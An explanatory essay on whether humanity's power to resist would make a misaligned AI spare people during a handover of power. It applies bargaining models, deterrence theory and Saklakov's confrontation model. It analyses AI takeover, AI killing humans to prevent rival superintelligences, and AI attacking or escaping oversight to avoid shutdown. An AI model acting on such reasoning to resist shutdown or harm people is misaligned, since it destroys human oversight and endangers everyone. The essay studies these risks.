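# Human capacity to resist as an AI's reason to spare humanity

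## What leverage means when power passes to AI

Human leverage over artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to make an AI system lose something if it treats them unacceptably, either by damaging it or by withholding something it needs. Leverage matters most during a handover, the period in which effective control over the economy, armed force and government passes from humans to AI systems. Humans could consent to a handover, as companies, ministries and armies leave more and more decisions to AI systems that decide better than people do, or AI systems could take control by force. Either way, there would probably be a period when AI systems were already strong but people could still do them serious harm. Some writers on AI risk think this remaining strength could secure humanity a tolerable future, while others think it would give an AI its best reason to kill people.

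Developers do not write goals into a modern AI system directly; the system picks them up in training. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), gives this as one reason to expect misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what its developers or humanity intended. He adds that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, and people hold most of those now. A takeover is the seizure of effectively all power by misaligned AI systems. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, excludes cases in which the AIs bought their power from humans and largely kept their side of the deal. Such a handover would put AI in charge without a takeover.

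Human politics has a rough parallel in the ruler who has lost the country but still commands some troops. He can make his removal bloody, and others have often offered him inducements to leave. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric, in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), describes exile as a "golden parachute". Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin of Uganda to a Saudi villa. Some rulers refuse to go. During Ivory Coast's crisis of 2010–11, Barack Obama promised President Laurent Gbagbo a post as a visiting scholar at Boston University, according to Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016), but Gbagbo stayed, fought and was arrested. Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela could have left about a week and a half before American forces captured him on 3 January 2026, according to the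 US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, in Business Today's *He could have left Venezuela* (2026).

An exit is worth taking only if it stays safe. Krcmaric found that before 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders. That year, states agreed to create the International Criminal Court and Britain arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile. Unlike these leaders, humanity would have no foreign country to retreat to, and the AI promising it safety could later break that promise. An AI that expects to win a fight might therefore offer people concessions to stand down, but it is harder to know whether it would keep honoring them once people could no longer fight.

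### Survival, a share of resources, and power

"Sparing" humanity can mean several things, which differ enormously in how much an AI would have to give up. Keeping people alive requires the least. Redwood Research argues that without some reason to do so, an AI with effectively all power would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, but that working around them would slow that expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under one billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually reach. Survival could still be grim, since an AI that cared only very slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter.

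Survival doesn't guarantee humanity a decent share of resources. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov expects that humanity may well live on comfortably with a sliver of the available resources, while AIs take nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies that an expanding civilisation could reach. The AIs would give up almost nothing by leaving people that sliver. An AI that readily lets people survive may still have strong reason to fight over a large share, such as half the galaxies, because it would be giving up half of everything.

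Humans might also bargain for continued power. In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov distinguishes a humanity that merely persists from one whose members can grow as capable as any AI, with no fixed ceiling on how much they matter. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* applies to disempowerment the philosophical distinction between "power to", the ability to bring about what one wants, and "power over", the ability to control others. Humans kept rich by a benevolent AI would have plenty of power to do things but no power over the AI. Power is awkward to bargain over because the amount humans keep affects how they would fare in a later fight. Goldstein's example is an off-switch, which would weaken an AI that agreed to it.

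### Damage and withheld cooperation

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing someone into giving it up. Brute force works against weeds and floods, but coercion needs an opponent with something to lose. Schelling wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". Humans' power to hurt an AI would lie in shutting systems down, sabotaging them, and destroying the chips and data centres on which developers train and run them.

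Superior strength does not automatically cancel this kind of leverage, because an army that can stop another army may still be unable to prevent it from doing terrible harm. Schelling observed that for most of history, a side had to win before it could do the most harm to the enemy's population, but nuclear weapons let a country devastate an opponent it could never defeat. Humanity's leverage over a stronger AI would likewise depend on being able to hurt it without being able to defeat it.

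A deterrent threat, which is a threat to do harm only if the other side misbehaves, also needs a believable promise that good behaviour will keep the other side safe. If people intended to destroy an AI whatever it did, their ability to do so would give it no reason to behave well. Schelling's story of Genghis Khan shows how a conqueror's view of the defeated can depend on their usefulness. Early in his career, the Khan followed the Mongol rule that the victor's safety required killing the defeated. Later he found that captives were more useful alive, driven ahead of his army as the first victims of any resistance, so he spared them, though not on decent terms.

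Leverage can also come from withholding labour or goods. Gene Sharp, the theorist of nonviolent resistance, argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers generate no power of their own and depend on the cooperation of the population and its institutions. According to Brian Martin's review, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Sharp thought the governed supply things such as labour, skills, material resources and the authority that makes people obey. An AI that relied on human miners, electricians and chip-factory technicians would depend on cooperation in the same way. Schelling wrote that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration", so killing the technicians could give the AI control of the factory but would stop chip production.

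People can lose the two kinds of leverage at different times. A strike gives them no leverage over a self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machines and infrastructure to survive and multiply if every human died, but they might still be able to wreck its equipment. Another AI might protect its data centres very well and still need people to supply them.

### The bargaining model of war

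Political scientists have a simple bargaining model of when a strong party would rather settle than fight. "Bargaining" here means any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, with or without formal negotiations, a broad sense that Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* takes from Schelling.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon treats war as a costly lottery and asks what could stop rational parties from reaching a deal they would both prefer to it. Because war is costly, both sides would have done better to agree on its outcome beforehand, whatever that outcome was. Suppose two parties dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them ($50 on average, less the $20), so both would prefer any of the many splits that give each side more than $30.

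Goldstein applies this model to AI, using a version that Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out in full. Let the whole prize be worth 1. The AI wins a war with probability p, the winner takes everything, and fighting destroys a share d of the prize, the cost of conflict. Then:

- The AI's value of fighting is p(1−d).
- The humans' value of fighting is (1−p)(1−d).
- The most humans can obtain by agreement is 1−p(1−d), because the AI would rather fight than accept less than p(1−d).

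By the same reasoning, the humans would fight rather than accept less than (1−p)(1−d), so the AI's share in any peaceful deal lies between p(1−d) and 1−(1−p)(1−d). Goldstein's text loosely gives the range as p(1−d) to (1−p)(1−d). Those endpoints are each side's value of war, and they are equal when the sides are evenly matched. The correct range always has width d, the amount that war would destroy.

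| AI's chance of winning (p) | Share destroyed (d) | AI's value of fighting | Humans' value of fighting | Most humans can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0199 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

In an even fight that would destroy a fifth of the prize, humans can expect a settlement that gives them between 0.4 and 0.6 of it. If the AI would win 99 times in 100 and the fight would destroy only a hundredth of the prize, they can get at most about 0.02. With the same odds but a fifth of the prize destroyed, as in the table's third row, the maximum rises to about 0.21.

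Rewriting the humans' maximum as (1−p)(1−d) + d shows why. The first term is what they could expect from fighting. As p approaches 1, that term disappears and only d remains, so a party that is certain to lose has no leverage except the damage it can do by fighting.

A side that is certain to lose may get much less than that maximum. In Powell's version, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and gets everything saved by avoiding war. If humans make the offer to an AI that is sure to win, they keep d. If the AI makes the offer, the humans' alternative is worth nothing, so in the model they would accept nothing.

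Leverage also depends on who bears the damage. Fearon's version counts each side's losses from war separately, and the most humans can demand depends only on what the AI would lose. Humans' own losses just lower the least they would accept. A war that killed billions of people but barely inconvenienced the AI would leave them with almost no leverage. The AI's losses include production that stops when war breaks out, so withheld labour counts too. Goldstein therefore suggests more trade between humans and AIs to make peace more valuable.

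Fearon measures the losses from conflict against the value of the prize, which makes sabotage a weak source of leverage. To an AI that aims to control billions of galaxies, the loss of every data centre on Earth might matter mostly as a delay. On Redwood Research's figures, a patient AI delayed by some months would lose less than a billionth of what it will eventually have. An impatient AI would lose far more from the same delay. But keeping people alive would also take only a tiny fraction of the AI's eventual resources, so very slight leverage might be enough to secure survival, though far too little to secure a fair share.

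All this depends on conditions that could easily fail. Fearon assumes that both sides know there is one true probability of victory, that neither likes to gamble, and that they can divide the prize finely. If each party in the $100 dispute is sure it will win, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs, because scores on AI tests do not translate into odds in a war and people who see AI as a mere tool may take their own victory for granted. The prize may also be hard to divide. Fearon's example is a throne, which only one prince can occupy, and control of an off-switch seems similar, though Fearon thinks side-payments can usually get round the difficulty.

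Even a deal that both sides prefer to war can fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. Shifts in power over time, which the static model leaves out, are an obvious cause. Goldstein also limits the model to AIs of roughly human-level power. People do not bargain with the ants whose hills they step on, and he expects the cost of conflict to shrink as the gap in power grows. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at practically every task, could push p towards 1 and d towards 0 together, and both terms of the humans' maximum would fall towards zero. The bargaining window is the period when AI systems are strong enough to bargain with and humans can still impose a serious cost on them.

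### Four views of human leverage

On the most direct reading of the model, leverage protects people. An AI spares them because fighting them takes a lot of resources, and it loses that reason when fighting them becomes easy.

Others hold that leverage endangers those who have it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Powell notes that a state may prefer war to paying for deterrence indefinitely.

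Greenblatt and others think humans may not need leverage, because keeping them alive would take so few resources that an AI might do it out of slight concern for them, or as part of a trade with someone else who cares about them.

The remaining view is that humans could secure lasting guarantees if they used their leverage early. Goldstein, for instance, proposes giving AIs property rights and a place in democratic institutions, so that they would have something of their own to lose by breaking the peace.

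## The view that AI would spare people only while they can fight back

The view that leverage protects people combines the claims that leverage is enough to make even an indifferent AI settle with humans and that nothing else is. Philosophers argued about versions of both long before anyone worried about AI.

### Hobbes and Hume on the weak

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes held that people are by nature nearly equal, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". The weak can kill the strong by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger, so nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Fear of death then gives people a motive for peace, and by reasoning they can find terms on which each gives up his claim to everything, provided the others do too.

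In Hobbes's account, people's near-equality in the power to kill one another leads first to war rather than safety, because each person fears the others and tries to overpower them before they overpower him. Agreements hold only through "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture", so he wanted a sovereign to enforce them. Even the strong agree to set up a sovereign, he argued, because none of them can dominate the rest by force. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a later chapter of the same book, he wrote that a man "of power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule the others "according to his own discretion". Hobbes was explaining God's right to rule, and he pictured this man defending his subjects as well as ruling them, but they would have had no agreement to hold him to.

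In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a case closer to that of humans facing a superior AI. He imagined rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" but not justice, and that they would hold their possessions only by our permission.

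This follows from Hume's account of what justice is for. Rules of property exist because they are useful, and they lapse where they have no use, as when shipwrecked people seize whatever might save them. A party that nobody can hurt gains nothing by respecting the property of the weak. *Hume on Resentment* (1980) reads the passage as adding a new condition of justice to the two in Hume's earlier *Treatise*, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. The new condition is that people must not be too unequal in their ability to make others feel their resentment. This ability is close to what Schelling later called the power to hurt.

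Hume was describing duties, not predicting behaviour, and he left the weak some protection in human "compassion and kindness". An AI indifferent to human welfare would have neither. Hume knew this protection could fail even among humans. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in the position he described, and they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He was more hopeful about women, because he thought that although united men could keep them down by force everywhere, women commonly broke up the men's alliance by winning individual men over. A group with little strength may still have leverage if the stronger side is divided.

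### Barnett's case for a settlement

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI, argues that a misaligned AI would probably rather settle with humans than fight them. He made this argument in comments under Chris Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. The paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because taking power would serve a wide range of misaligned goals. Barnett replied that the same reasoning wrongly implies that countries, which also have conflicting goals, would constantly attack weaker neighbours. They don't, because war is usually riskier and more wasteful than trade.

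The argument does not rely on goodwill. Barnett points out that simple economic models rarely predict war as the norm, even though they assume people care nothing for strangers. He also asks people whether genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, would try to disempower ordinary humans. He finds that most expect trade and compromise, even if the newcomers become vastly more powerful. People worried about AI tend to explain this by saying that the newcomers would share human values. In the economic models, however, peace holds because of the losses war would bring.

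Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected in a comment on Leong's post that humans might overrate their chances of winning. In his example, the AI expects to win with 99% probability, while humans think they have a 50% chance. In the bargaining model, if war would destroy a share d of the prize, the AI would insist on at least 0.99(1−d) of the prize and the humans on at least 0.5(1−d). A deal could satisfy both sides only if war would destroy about a third or more of the prize (d ≥ 0.33).

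Barnett accepted that such a war is plausible, but not that it is the default. He said that humans already misjudge their wars with one another, yet most people at any given time live outside a war zone, and he asked why making one side more rational would produce more war. Wei Dai answered that people can judge their chances against other humans from a long record of past wars, but have no such record for AI. This seems a good answer, because a rational AI can't correct human overconfidence just by being rational. It would have to demonstrate its strength, and a convincing demonstration might do great harm or give away a military advantage.

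Barnett also says that these models are robust to differences in power. A deal still exists when power is unequal, but its terms move in the AI's favour as its chance of winning rises. In *Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure to trade with partly misaligned AIs, an imagined AI that would almost certainly win offers humans 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid the small chance of losing. Humans would get exactly that share in the model if they had a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning and fighting destroyed nothing. If four billion galaxies are reachable, that share would still be four million galaxies.

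### What humans could ask for

One critic granted Barnett that a rational AI would negotiate, and asked what humans would gain. If the AI can exterminate humanity at some loss to itself, humans can demand at most that loss in compensation. In the bargaining model, this is the case where the AI is certain to win and humans can get at most d.

The critic doubts that this would secure a decent life for everyone. Barnett has suggested that the universe is so big that humans could be far richer than today with 0.01% of it. But the deal has to work early on, when the AI has little beyond the Earth, and people need much more than 0.01% of that. An AI that wanted to expand across the universe would also value resources most at this stage, because the universe is expanding and each delay puts some of it permanently out of reach.

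The critic estimates that housing everyone at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take over 5% of the world's land. This is slightly too high, because at that density 8.2 billion people would need about 6.3 million square kilometres, which is 4.2% of the world's roughly 149 million. The estimate is right for habitable land, of which they would need about 5.5%. It also covers more than housing, because Bangladesh's density counts its fields as well as its towns. People currently use far more land than this. Farming alone uses 34% of all land and 44% of habitable land, and the critic thinks reducing this would take many years.

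Humans would have to threaten damage on the same scale. Killing them might use far fewer of the AI's resources than supporting them, even if they resisted, so they would need to threaten to destroy resources deliberately. The critic doubts that every nuclear weapon on Earth would be enough against AI systems too widely spread for anyone to switch off. The critic gives no calculation to support this judgement, and whether it is right depends on how much of the AI's equipment people could reach.

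The settlement in this comparison would also have to give humans a lot. Because the critic is asking whether a settlement would justify hurrying to build AI, it must provide at least today's living standards for everyone, and preferably better ones for the more than 6.5 billion people who live on less than $30 a day. A deal might instead save only a small part of humanity, which the critic does not count as a reason to press on. According to the critic, Barnett himself estimates around a 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction, if AI transforms the economy this century.

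To merely survive, humans would need to threaten far less than the destruction of a twentieth of the world's land. Redwood Research estimates that working around people would delay the AI by about a month, so humans would only have to threaten to set it back by about that long. The AI's patience makes little difference, because an AI that hardly minds losing a month to a war would also hardly mind losing a month to keep people alive.

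### Thompson's sanction game

A threat also has to be believable. Humans gain nothing by fighting a war they are certain to lose, so an AI might ignore their threat to fight. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models when humans would carry out a punishment. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. It moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can either do nothing or pay to take the zinc back and punish the AI, for instance with fines, limits on its electricity and computing power, or loss of internet access.

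The table gives Thompson's payoffs, with made-up numbers in brackets as an illustration.

| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | Eₐ (3) | Eₕ (3) |
| The AI steals and humans do nothing | Sₐ (5) | −Hₕ (−4) |
| The AI steals and humans punish it | −Pₐ (−2) | −Cₕ (−1) |

The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft, so Sₐ > Eₐ > −Pₐ. We can solve the game by starting from the last move. After a theft, humans lose 1 if they punish and 4 if they give in, so they punish. The AI foresees this and trades, because it gets 3 from trading and −2 from punished theft. If humans would instead lose 6 by punishing, they would give in and lose 4, so the AI would steal.

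Peaceful trade therefore requires that the AI prefer trading to being punished (Eₐ > −Pₐ) and that humans prefer punishing to giving in (−Cₕ > −Hₕ). A harsher punishment doesn't help if humans would not carry it out. Thompson adds that humans may sensibly tolerate small harms, as societies tolerate some crime, so an AI could take what it wants in instalments, each too small to be worth punishing. He applies the same logic to an AI that wants political power, where instalments would be especially dangerous because each one could make the next harder to punish.

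In this game punishment always works. Suppose instead that it works with probability q, and that when it fails the AI keeps the zinc while humans suffer the theft and bear the cost of the attempt. The AI then trades only if q is above (Sₐ−Eₐ)/(Sₐ+Pₐ), and humans punish only if q is above Cₕ/Hₕ. With the numbers in the table, the thresholds are about 29% and 25%. So people could lose their protection well before they lost all their power, because the AI would start stealing while humans could still punish it successfully more than one time in four.

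The game also assumes that humans can respond to the AI's first move. They could after a theft of zinc, but not if the AI had disarmed or killed them. Thompson calls his AI superintelligent, though the game fits only an AI too weak to do that. He accepts that sanctions fail against an AI that can evade or undo them, and that such an AI would always steal in a single encounter. But he argues that competition between AIs or an interest in future human output might restrain it.

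### From rivals to ants

Barnett claims that the models still apply despite differences in power, based on the AI's chance of winning. Goldstein uses an ant-hill comparison to argue that they don't apply to a vastly stronger AI, based on the losses from conflict. Those losses shrink as the gap in power widens, which narrows the range of possible deals. Agreements also take effort to negotiate and monitor, and once that burden exceeds the losses from fighting, the AI does better to ignore the humans and go ahead with its plans. Goldstein's analysis covers only the wide middle range in which AI systems are dangerous but still have to consider how humans will respond.

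Much of the classic case for AI catastrophe starts beyond that range. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the case relies heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to seize power faces much more complicated trade-offs. On the protective view, an AI could settle with humans at first and still cause a catastrophe later. The numbers below are again only illustrative and use the bargaining model's formula for the most that humans can obtain.

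| Strength of the AI | Chance it wins | Share war destroys | Most humans can obtain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than humans | 5% | 20% | 96% | It obeys, or humans shut it down |
| A rival | 50% | 20% | 60% | A substantial settlement, or war through misjudgement |
| Almost sure to win, at some cost | 99% | 5% | 6% | Humans survive on modest terms |
| Vastly stronger | 100% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | The AI does whatever is convenient |

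If this view is right, an AI could treat people well for years and then stop because they could no longer hurt it, even though its goals had not changed. Good behaviour from an AI that humans can still punish would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

Barnett and Thompson show how leverage could be enough to protect people from an AI with no concern for them, but not that people need it. The claim that people are safe only while they have leverage requires the further assumption that the AI has no other reason to spare them. Let c be the share of its eventual resources that the AI gives up by sparing people, d the share it would lose by fighting them, and v the value it places on their survival for any other reason, measured in the same units. The AI spares people if v + d is greater than c. The view sets v at zero, so people are spared only if d is greater than c. Greenblatt,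 who finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, puts c at well under a billionth. If he is right, an AI that valued human survival at even a billionth of its eventual resources would spare people who had no leverage left.

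## The view that the power to resist is a reason to kill

The rule that an AI spares people if v + d is greater than c leaves out any harm that survivors could later do to the AI. If the AI expects to lose a share h of its eventual resources to people it has left alive, it spares them only if v + d is greater than c + h. Anything that makes people better at fighting raises d, which protects them, but it may also raise h, which endangers them. Those who think leverage endangers people expect h to rise more than d.

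### A second superintelligence

Soares applies this reasoning to an AI that has already beaten humanity. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he accepts that people alone might have no chance against a superintelligence, but argues that people who have just built one could build another, which might be a serious rival. To stop them without killing them, the AI would have to watch people everywhere and shut down every attempt, while they tried to evade the monitoring. Soares thinks killing them would be much easier. He treats this as an additional reason, because he expects an indifferent AI to kill people anyway for the energy it could extract from the biosphere and the sun.

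*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, makes the same argument. MIRI expects a superintelligence to get rid of all its rivals for good if it has an easy way to do so.

The danger that people will build a second superintelligence is harder to remove than a threat to wreck data centres. It comes from their knowledge and their access to chips, so taking away their weapons would not end it. People could also pose this danger without being hostile, since a company might build the second superintelligence simply to make money.

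The AI might not need to watch everyone, though. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development by tracking AI hardware and confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. If human governments could do that, an AI that had defeated them could presumably do it too, or keep the chips for itself. This control would become harder if people learned to build a superintelligence with much less hardware.

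Another reader of Soares's post doubted that humans would be a superintelligence's main worry. A superintelligence is far better than people at building another superintelligence, so on this view it has more to fear from AIs that it or its rivals create. But an AI worried about several dangers might still remove the easiest one to eliminate.

### Why weaker AIs might kill more people

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that defeated humans would hardly matter to a very powerful AI. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources on security.

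A weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threat. It might also be unable to make sure people are harmless without killing them. Christiano therefore thinks weak AIs are more likely than very powerful ones to kill people to win. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions closer to 50% than 99%.

He thought war between powerful AIs was an even more likely cause of human extinction. Expanding a few days sooner would gain AIs as a whole almost nothing, but it could win one of them a much larger share of resources at the others' expense. An AI fighting an equal might therefore seize resources that people need to live, even if it would not have done so in peacetime. Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. In effect, they disagree about how long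 AIs would stay weak enough, relative to humans or to one another, for small advantages to matter.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people in expectation, or about two billion of the 8.2 billion alive, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He assumes here that industrial expansion does not cause extinction. If extinction accounts for five of those 25 percentage points, the takeover would kill about a fifth of humanity on average in the other cases. Greenblatt stresses how speculative his estimate is, and thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody.

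Like Christiano, he expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to secure a very high chance of success otherwise. An AI that had won only partial control might also exterminate most people afterwards to keep that control. Failed takeovers could kill many more. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for instance in a pandemic.

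Greenblatt doubts that a very slight concern for people would prevent many of these deaths. Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of winning from 98% to 99%. By sparing them, it would give up about a hundredth of everything it could win. That is ten million times Greenblatt's upper estimate of what it would lose by working around people later, which is a billionth of its resources.

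### A model of confrontation

Most of this argument is informal, but Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by attacking the people who can shut it down. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.

Time in the model passes in steps. While humans remain in control, the AI earns one unit of value per step, and in each step there is a probability p that humans shut it down permanently, whatever it has done. The AI can instead attack, which always works. If it attacks, it loses C units once and earns nothing in that step. Afterwards it earns one unit per step forever, with no risk of shutdown.

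A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience. A unit of value one step from now is worth γ units today, so an AI with γ close to 1 cares almost as much about the future as about the present. The chance that the AI is still running after t steps is (1−p)ᵗ. Adding up the discounted value of all future steps gives:

- Staying under human control is worth 1/(1−γ(1−p)).
- Attacking at once is worth γ/(1−γ) − C.
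- The AI gains by attacking if C is less than γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

For example, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 values one unit per step forever at 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the total falls to about 50, so removing the risk is worth up to half of everything the AI could have. Over 100 steps, a 1% risk per step adds up to a 63% chance of shutdown.

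Saklakov gets a similar result for the same AI. Attacking is worth 99 units before subtracting its cost, because the AI earns nothing in the step when it attacks. Staying is worth 50.25 units, so the AI gains by attacking if the cost is below 48.75 units, or nearly 49 steps' worth of value. The table also applies his formula to smaller risks than those in his examples.

| Discount factor (γ) | Risk of shutdown per step (p) | The AI attacks if the cost is below |
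|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | It would not attack even at no cost |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | It would not attack even at no cost |

An impatient AI tolerates a high risk of shutdown because it cares little about the future that an attack would secure. A patient AI may also tolerate the risk if it is small enough. Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to remove any means of shutting it down. This is true if the AI is patient enough, because at any fixed risk above zero, the gain from attacking grows without limit as γ approaches 1. But for an AI of a given patience, humans can remove the incentive by making shutdown rare enough.

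As MIRI points out, an AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it isn't shut down, so the model does not require the AI to fear death.

Saklakov then considers how humans would respond. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, people who know this will try to shut it down first. The AI expects them to, so it has no reason to hold back. Peace can be stable only if an attack would leave the AI worse off, and even then people might strike first because they wrongly suspect the AI.

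His main remedy is to give the AI values by which attacking people would be extremely bad. Strong institutional controls could have the same effect by making an attack likely to fail or to damage the AI's interests. In his model, the human power to damage an AI that attacks makes peace easier by raising C, but the readiness to shut down an AI that has not attacked makes peace harder by raising p.

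### Standing dangers and deterrent threats

In Saklakov's model, the risk of shutdown is a standing danger, which the AI faces even if it behaves well. Under a deterrent threat, the AI's own choice determines whether it is harmed. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, gives the example of a driver who blocks another car by putting his own in its way. The threat is passive because the other driver decides whether they collide. Only a deterrent threat like this gives an AI a reason to spare people, because the AI can escape a standing danger only by removing its source.

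The economist Roger Myerson (2018) writes in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance of punishment without one. Suppose humans would manage to shut down a misbehaving AI 60% of the time, but would also shut down a well-behaved one 50% of the time. The difference is only 10 percentage points. If they could stop a misbehaving AI just 20% of the time but always left a well-behaved one alone, the difference would be 20 points, so they would have a stronger deterrent despite having less power to resist.

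By this measure, the threat in Saklakov's model has a negative value. An AI that leaves humans in control faces a 1% risk of shutdown in every step, while one that attacks faces none, so attacking is the better choice for the AI. If humans could promise never to shut down a well-behaved AI, p would be zero for that AI. Staying under human control would then be worth 100 and attacking at most 99, so the AI would not attack even if humans had no way to hurt it.

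The model makes peace look too easy, because its AI earns the same amount before and after a takeover and can gain only security. A real misaligned AI might also want the resources that people hold. To protect those resources, humans would need to threaten the AI as well as promise it something.

Myerson expects weak countries to have more trouble convincing others that they will fight, and powerful ones to have more trouble convincing others that they will hold back. If this carries over to AI, the humans' problem would change during a handover. At first they are the stronger side, and an AI has good reason to doubt that they will leave it alone, since developers routinely replace and retrain their systems. Later, as the humans weaken, the AI might doubt that they would dare to fight.

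Humans would also find it easier to keep power than to regain it. Schelling observes that someone using a threat to make an opponent act often has to hurt it until it complies, while someone using a threat to stop it from acting can wait. People trying to force an AI to return power might have to attack it continually, which would give it an immediate reason to disable them, whereas people defending what they still had could leave it alone.

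The second superintelligence Soares describes is mostly a danger that the AI would face however it treated people. Humans could use it as a deterrent only if they would build it when the AI mistreated them and refrain otherwise. But nobody can easily promise this on behalf of every company and government on Earth, and one group that broke the promise would be enough to create a rival to an AI that had treated people well.

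It also matters whether people's power to retaliate would survive a surprise attack. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of Schelling's book, compares two gunslingers with two nuclear powers. A gunslinger who doesn't shoot first will probably die before she can shoot back, so each has to fire as soon as she suspects the other. If both nuclear powers can retaliate after a first strike, each has much less reason to strike first. If an AI could destroy all of humanity's leverage in one attack, that leverage would give it a reason to attack.

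### Other ways to remove the danger

Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds, but it could fail. Suppose failure leads to permanent shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the AI would need a better than 51% chance of success to justify attacking, even if attacking had no other drawback. If humans cut the risk to 0.1%, the threshold would rise to about 92%. Saklakov also leaves out the possibility that an AI that expected its chances to improve might do better to wait.

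A successful attack also need not kill anyone. Saklakov counts disabling an off-switch or escaping oversight as confrontation, and in his model success at either makes the AI completely safe. So the model gives an AI a reason to take away people's power over it. It gives the AI a reason to kill them only if, as Soares says, living people would remain dangerous and guarding against them would be harder than killing them.

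Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, disputed this in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argued that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources, and not much energy compared with what human bodies use. He added that the same systems could run people's homes and the technology around them.

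This is a good answer for an AI that already controls a large economy, because it makes both h and the resources needed to reduce it tiny. It is much weaker for an AI in the middle of a war, which may have no superintelligent police to spare. Even at its strongest, it means only that an indifferent AI would need a very small reason to prefer guarding people to killing them, and that reason would have to come from elsewhere.

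A deal might remove the danger as well. Schelling discusses the end of the Second World War in a passage of *Arms and Influence* quoted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). Italy, Japan and Germany could no longer win, but they could still "exact a price in pain and treasure". The United States wanted a Japanese government that could order soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender, so that American forces would not have to fight them one group at a time. An AI might similarly want to leave human governments in place if people would obey their orders to stop fighting. Greenblatt suggests in his notes for Redwood Research that killing fewer people could also help an AI keep human allies for a while.

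To reduce the risk of a rival, the AI could ask humans to stop building superintelligence. Some people would gladly agree. MIRI, for example, already wants an effective worldwide ban. The AI would still need to check that everyone complied, and humans would be giving up leverage they might need if the AI broke its side of the deal.

### Danger at middling strength

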